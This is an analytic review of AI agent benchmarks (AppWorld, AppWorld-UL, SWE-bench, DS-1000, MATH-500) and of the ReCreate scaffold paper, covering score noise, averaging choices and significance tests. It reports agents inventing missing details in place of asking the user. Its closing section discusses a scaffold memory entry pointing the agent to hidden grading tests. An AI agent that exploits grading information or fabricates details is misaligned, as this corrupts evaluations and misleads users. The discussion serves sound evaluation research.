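Doubling the trained agent's step limit per run from 50 to 100 and nearly doubling its text limit raised its average score by 4 points on the normal tasks and by more than 11 on the challenge tasks.

In results that Zhai and colleagues compiled, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on AppWorld's official solutions, rewritten as step-by-step runs, passed 6.2% of the normal tasks, while the same model trained by trial and error with LOOP passed 71.3%. People who already knew the apps wrote the official solutions, so training on them probably gives a model little practice in exploring or recovering from errors.

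Training sometimes adds less. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 147 training and development tasks. Their main method raised its combined score from 46.2% to 65.1%, and a rival method reached 68.7%. Several larger models scored higher than that in the same test without being trained on these tasks.

Readers can easily mistake a trained agent for the untrained model. Stanford AIMS Lab's page ranks "Qwen3-14B" first with 73.2%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 62.1%. CANOPY's two test scores combine to exactly 73.2%, so the "Qwen3-14B" row almost certainly shows CANOPY's trained agent. The untrained model would score about 23%.

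### A tidy world with a silent user

AppWorld's apps are easier for an agent to use than real ones. Every function is documented and returns structured data, whereas real websites change their layout, show pop-ups and ask for security codes. Doing well in AppWorld shows that an agent can plan a long job and keep track of details, but not that it can find the right button on a crowded page. This limitation matters less for assistants that use apps through functions, as some real ones do. The fixed world also helps with testing, because every agent faces the same apps and data.

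A bigger gap is the lack of a user for the agent to consult. In the original tasks, the request is complete and correct, so the agent never needs to ask anything. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen and colleagues altered the requests or the data in 34 challenge scenarios so that the agent has to consult the user. Some requests are ambiguous, such as one for "the" workout note when the user has two. Others are impossible, such as when an email address doesn't exist. In a third group, the user has asked to approve certain steps first. Many of the 516 tasks combine these problems.

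A language model plays the user. It has a short list of facts that it may reveal if the agent asks the right question, and some of its answers change what the agent has to do. In one task, the user asks the agent to return everything from the last 32 orders, then learns that there aren't that many and corrects the number to four.

GPT-5.5, which had passed 85.3% of the original tasks, passed 41.8% of the new ones. When the prompt included the user's answers from the start, it passed 78.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from having to notice a problem and ask about it, rather than from the altered tasks being harder to carry out. Requests that left something out were the hardest of the three single types, with a pass rate of 38.2%. Some agents never noticed the gap, and others noticed it but made up the missing detail.

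The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of the tasks when it could write code, but only 27.3% when it called functions directly. Flaws in the simulated user are unlikely to explain such low scores. The researchers checked 312 of the simulated user's replies in GPT-5.5's runs and judged only four to be wrong, and GPT-5.5's score stayed between 39.2% and 44.5% when other models played the user.

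## One study that uses all four benchmarks

In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method in which one AI agent inspects another agent's past attempts and then improves that agent's scaffold. They tested it on parts of SWE-bench Verified, DS-1000, MATH-500 and AppWorld, as well as DA-Code. In the main experiments, GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the scaffold.

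### Thirteen test sets

The researchers chose Django and SymPy from SWE-bench Verified because these repositories have the most tasks. They also give size as the reason for their DS-1000 and DA-Code choices, and add that the three DS-1000 libraries represent work with arrays, tables and charts. However, Statistical Analysis is only the fourth-largest category in DA-Code, with 78 tasks, while Huang and colleagues list 79 for Data Insights.

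They split MATH-500 by subject to see how the method behaves on each, but used only three subjects and don't explain why they chose them. Those three contain 224 of the 500 problems and exclude all the geometry and precalculus. For AppWorld, they used both official test splits.

The scaffold-writing agent learns from a set of development tasks. For each SWE-bench, DS-1000 and DA-Code set, the researchers randomly chose 20 tasks for development and tested on the rest. For development in mathematics they used the 2024 AIME exams, and for AppWorld they used 30 tasks from its development split.

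The table shows ReCreate's scores from an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers varied the temperature only for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Test set | Tasks tested | One task is worth | Score, temperature 0 | Score, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Django | 211 | 0.5 points | 60.7% | 63.5% |
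| | SymPy | 55 | 1.8 | 61.8% | 60.0% |
| DS-1000 | NumPy | 200 | 0.5 | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| | Pandas | 271 | 0.4 | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| | Matplotlib | 135 | 0.7 | 85.2% | 74.1% |
| DA-Code | Data Wrangling | 80 | 1.3 | 51.9% | 50.6% |
| | Machine Learning | 80 | 1.3 | 40.9% | 45.8% |
| | Statistical Analysis | 58 | 1.7 | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| MATH-500 | Algebra | 124 | 0.8 | 95.2% | 93.6% |
| | Number Theory | 62 | 1.6 | 100% | 100% |
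| | Counting and Probability | 38 | 2.6 | 100% | 97.4% |
| AppWorld | Normal | 168 | 0.6 | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| | Challenge | 417 | 0.2 | 37.4% | 38.9% |

When a test set is small, a single task can noticeably change the score. Two of the paper's SymPy scores, 63.64% and 61.82%, differ by only one task (35 and 34 out of 55). By the usual formula, the 95% interval around either score extends about 13 points each way.

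Counting and Probability has only 38 problems. At a score of 100%, the usual formula gives an error of zero. This is misleading because a model with a true pass rate of 91% would still get all 38 right about 3% of the time. A perfect score also leaves no room to show improvement.

Like RoboPhD, ReCreate may have had an advantage on DS-1000, because some test problems are probably near-copies of its development problems. For Pandas, the 20 development problems probably have around 40 close variants in the test set. The effect may be small, since ReCreate is designed to discard lessons that apply to only one task.

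Using tasks from Django and SymPy does not seem to have raised ReCreate's score much. ReCreate passed 162 of the 266 tasks from those two projects at temperature 0, or 60.9%. In a separate experiment on all 500 Verified tasks, with 20 development tasks from outside Verified, it passed 57.4%. The two experiments used different scaffolds, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much easier the two projects are.

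### One set of results, four averages

The choice of average matters more. These four averages all come from the temperature-0 column:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ten pass-or-fail sets | 73.8% |
| Mean of the four main benchmarks, after averaging the sets within each | 70.3% |
| Mean of all 13 sets, including DA-Code | 65.7% |
| Pooled pass rate: all passes divided by all 1,681 pass-or-fail tasks | 64.1% |

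The paper's main results show the same gap, with a plain mean of about 74% over the ten pass-or-fail sets and a pooled pass rate of about 65%. The plain mean is higher because it gives small, easy sets the same weight as large, hard ones, so one Counting and Probability problem affects it as much as 11 AppWorld Challenge tasks.

This can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose one agent passes four more Counting and Probability problems than another but 20 fewer Challenge tasks, and they tie on everything else. The first agent's plain mean is 0.6 points higher, although it passed 16 fewer tasks overall and its pooled rate is 1 point lower.

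Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because it weights each kind of work by the number of tasks in its benchmark. AppWorld Challenge makes up a quarter of the pool, but no one has shown that a quarter of the work people want from agents resembles its tasks. Averaging by benchmark, which gives each benchmark equal weight, is no more neutral. For a company that wants an agent for software repair, the SWE-bench scores are more useful than any of the four averages.

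The 13-set mean has another flaw, since it mixes pass rates with DA-Code's partial credit.

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and reported accuracy and cost separately for each benchmark, which preserves differences that a combined score would hide. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. They also surveyed earlier results and found that four or more of these models had been run in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, which makes it hard to build a fair average from published scores.

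### Two scores for the same setting

Claude Opus 4.5 also ran at temperature 0 in ReCreate's main experiments, so the temperature-0 column should have the same set-up as the main results. But the AppWorld Challenge score is 40.29% (168 tasks) in the main results and 37.41% (156 tasks) in the temperature table.

Hao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two figures may come from separate runs. GPT-5 mini always ran at temperature 1, because its interface allows no other value, and even a model at temperature 0 can write a different scaffold on a second run. If the figures do come from separate runs, the 2.9-point gap roughly indicates how much a score can vary without any deliberate change to the setup.

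Some of the paper's smaller findings depend on differences of about this size. In one test, the researchers removed the instructions and tools that help ReCreate choose what to edit. In another, they removed the step that merges lessons from several tasks. Average scores on SWE-bench, DA-Code and DS-1000 fell by 1.8 to 3.1 points. The full method scored higher in all six comparisons, which is some evidence that both parts help. But each of its three scores appears in two comparisons, so one lucky run would affect both.

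They also conclude that more development tasks help. ReCreate passed 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified with 20 development tasks, 60.4% with 50 and 60.8% with 100. At pass rates near 60%, a lead on 500 tasks has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gain from 20 to 100 development tasks is 3.4 points, so the trend is plausible but unproven.

Repeated runs would help settle such questions, though they are expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

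Averaging over many sets makes the total steadier. ReCreate's mean over 13 sets was 65.7% at temperature 0, 65.0% at 0.5 and 65.7% at 1, and Hao and colleagues conclude that its performance is comparable across temperatures. That is true of the mean, but the mean is of little use to a reader interested in charts. Matplotlib passes fell from 115 to 100 out of 135 between temperatures 0 and 1, while scores on other sets rose.

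The experiment also doesn't show whether the temperature of the model doing the tasks affects the results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it can, with DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding model, averaging 31.4% on SWE-bench Verified at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold.

### Whether the overall gain is real

Noise in individual sets does less to weaken the paper's main claim, that ReCreate beats the alternatives overall. Hao and colleagues compared it task by task with the best method from each of three groups: human-designed scaffolds, agents that improve themselves, and systems that generate agents automatically. They used McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the tasks on which one method passes and the other fails.

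The weakest of the three results is against ExpeL, a method that collects lessons from experience. The p-value is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 13 million tries.

The calculation treats the tasks as independent, but many are not, because AppWorld's tasks come in threes and DS-1000's problems share source questions. As a rough check, if all the tasks came in groups of three that always passed or failed together, the test statistic would shrink by a factor of √3, from about 5.4 to 3.1. The p-value would rise to about 0.002, which would still make chance an unlikely explanation.

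The McNemar's tests almost certainly leave out DA-Code, although the paper describes them as covering all 13 sets. The paper gives the number of tasks tested as 1,681, which is exactly the total for the ten sets outside DA-Code. All 13 would give 1,899. The reason is probably that McNemar's test only handles pass-or-fail results, and some DA-Code tasks earn partial credit.

A significant overall result also doesn't establish a gain on every benchmark. DS-1000 and AppWorld make up 71% of the 1,681 tasks, so large gains there could produce a tiny p-value even if ReCreate made no difference on SWE-bench. And the tests compare only the particular scaffolds that ReCreate wrote, so they don't show how often a new run would produce scaffolds as good.

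Results with other models make it less likely that a lucky scaffold explains the whole gain. ReCreate beat a human-designed scaffold on 12 of the 13 sets when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the tasks, and on all 13 when GPT-4o mini did. The average gains were 8.3 and 8.7 points, but these overstate the typical gain. With one of the models, a DS-1000 set improved by 37.6 points, and the average gain on the other 12 sets was about 6 points.

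### Five scaffolds and one model

Hao and colleagues argue that scaffolds designed by people limit what a model can do. As evidence, they compare five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Together the five agents solved 184 issues, while the best alone solved 147. Only 52 issues were solved by all five. The researchers conclude that the best scaffold missed 37 issues that the same model could solve with a different scaffold.

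But five runs of a single scaffold would also solve different issues. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this for two agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Five attempts | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scaffolds with GPT-4o (Lite) | 34% to 49% | 61% | 17% |
| One scaffold with DeepSWE-Preview (Verified) | 34% | 53% | 16% |
| One scaffold with Devstral-2 (Verified) | 64% | 76% | 49% |

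The benchmarks and models differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, the 12-point gap between the best scaffold and all five together is no larger than Devstral-2's gain from retrying. The best scaffold may therefore have missed some of the 37 issues by chance and might have solved them on a second attempt. To separate chance from real differences between scaffolds, someone would have to run each scaffold several times.

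The difference in the five scaffolds' own totals is better evidence that scaffolds matter. The best scaffold solved at least 28 more issues than any other, a lead of 9 points, while Bjarnason and colleagues' identical runs differed by at most 6 points. This lead still may not come from better reasoning in a single attempt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that some scaffolds generate several independent solutions and choose one, while others keep revising after failures, and that benchmark scores don't separate the effects of these strategies from the quality of one attempt.

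A scaffold can raise an agent's score without making it better at fixing bugs. Hao and colleagues found that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them. The evaluation software collected only uncommitted changes, so it received an empty patch and marked the task as failed. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

Scores in other comparisons also depend on both a model's ability and its compatibility with the scaffold. *Nex-N1* (2025) reports scores for several models on 100 random Verified tasks. GLM 4.6 scored between 56% and 57.5% in three scaffolds. MiniMax M2 scored 64.5% in Claude Code, 38% in Terminus 2 and 0% in OpenHands. Since MiniMax M2 solved more than half the tasks in Claude Code, its zero in OpenHands is almost certainly due to a technical fault. Including that zero in an average would make the model look much less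 capable than it is.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as passing 264 of 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 316 in a version of SWE-agent with more tools. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. Claims that changing the scaffold changes how models rank often rest on weaker evidence. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. Each result comes from one attempt at 15 customer-service tasks, so a single task changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

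### A stored note about the grading tests

ReCreate's scaffolds include a memory, a collection of written advice that the agent can search while it works. The paper prints three of the entries for Django, including an instruction to always run the fail-to-pass tests "mentioned in expected_tests.txt" before submitting.

The agent isn't supposed to know which tests those are. The memory conflicts with the same scaffold's rules, which describe the grading tests as hidden and forbid the agent to read test files or try to discover what the tests contain.

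The paper doesn't explain the entry or where the file was. The entry may be innocent, because the agent that rewrites the scaffold is allowed to inspect the grading results of development tasks. It may have seen the file there and written advice that the working agent could never follow. If the file was also present during testing, the working agent could have learned the names of the grading tests, which often hint at the behaviour being checked. The printed memory alone doesn't show which of these happened, and it isn't evidence that anyone meant to give the agent an advantage. Transcripts of the Django test runs would show whether the working agent ever opened such a file.
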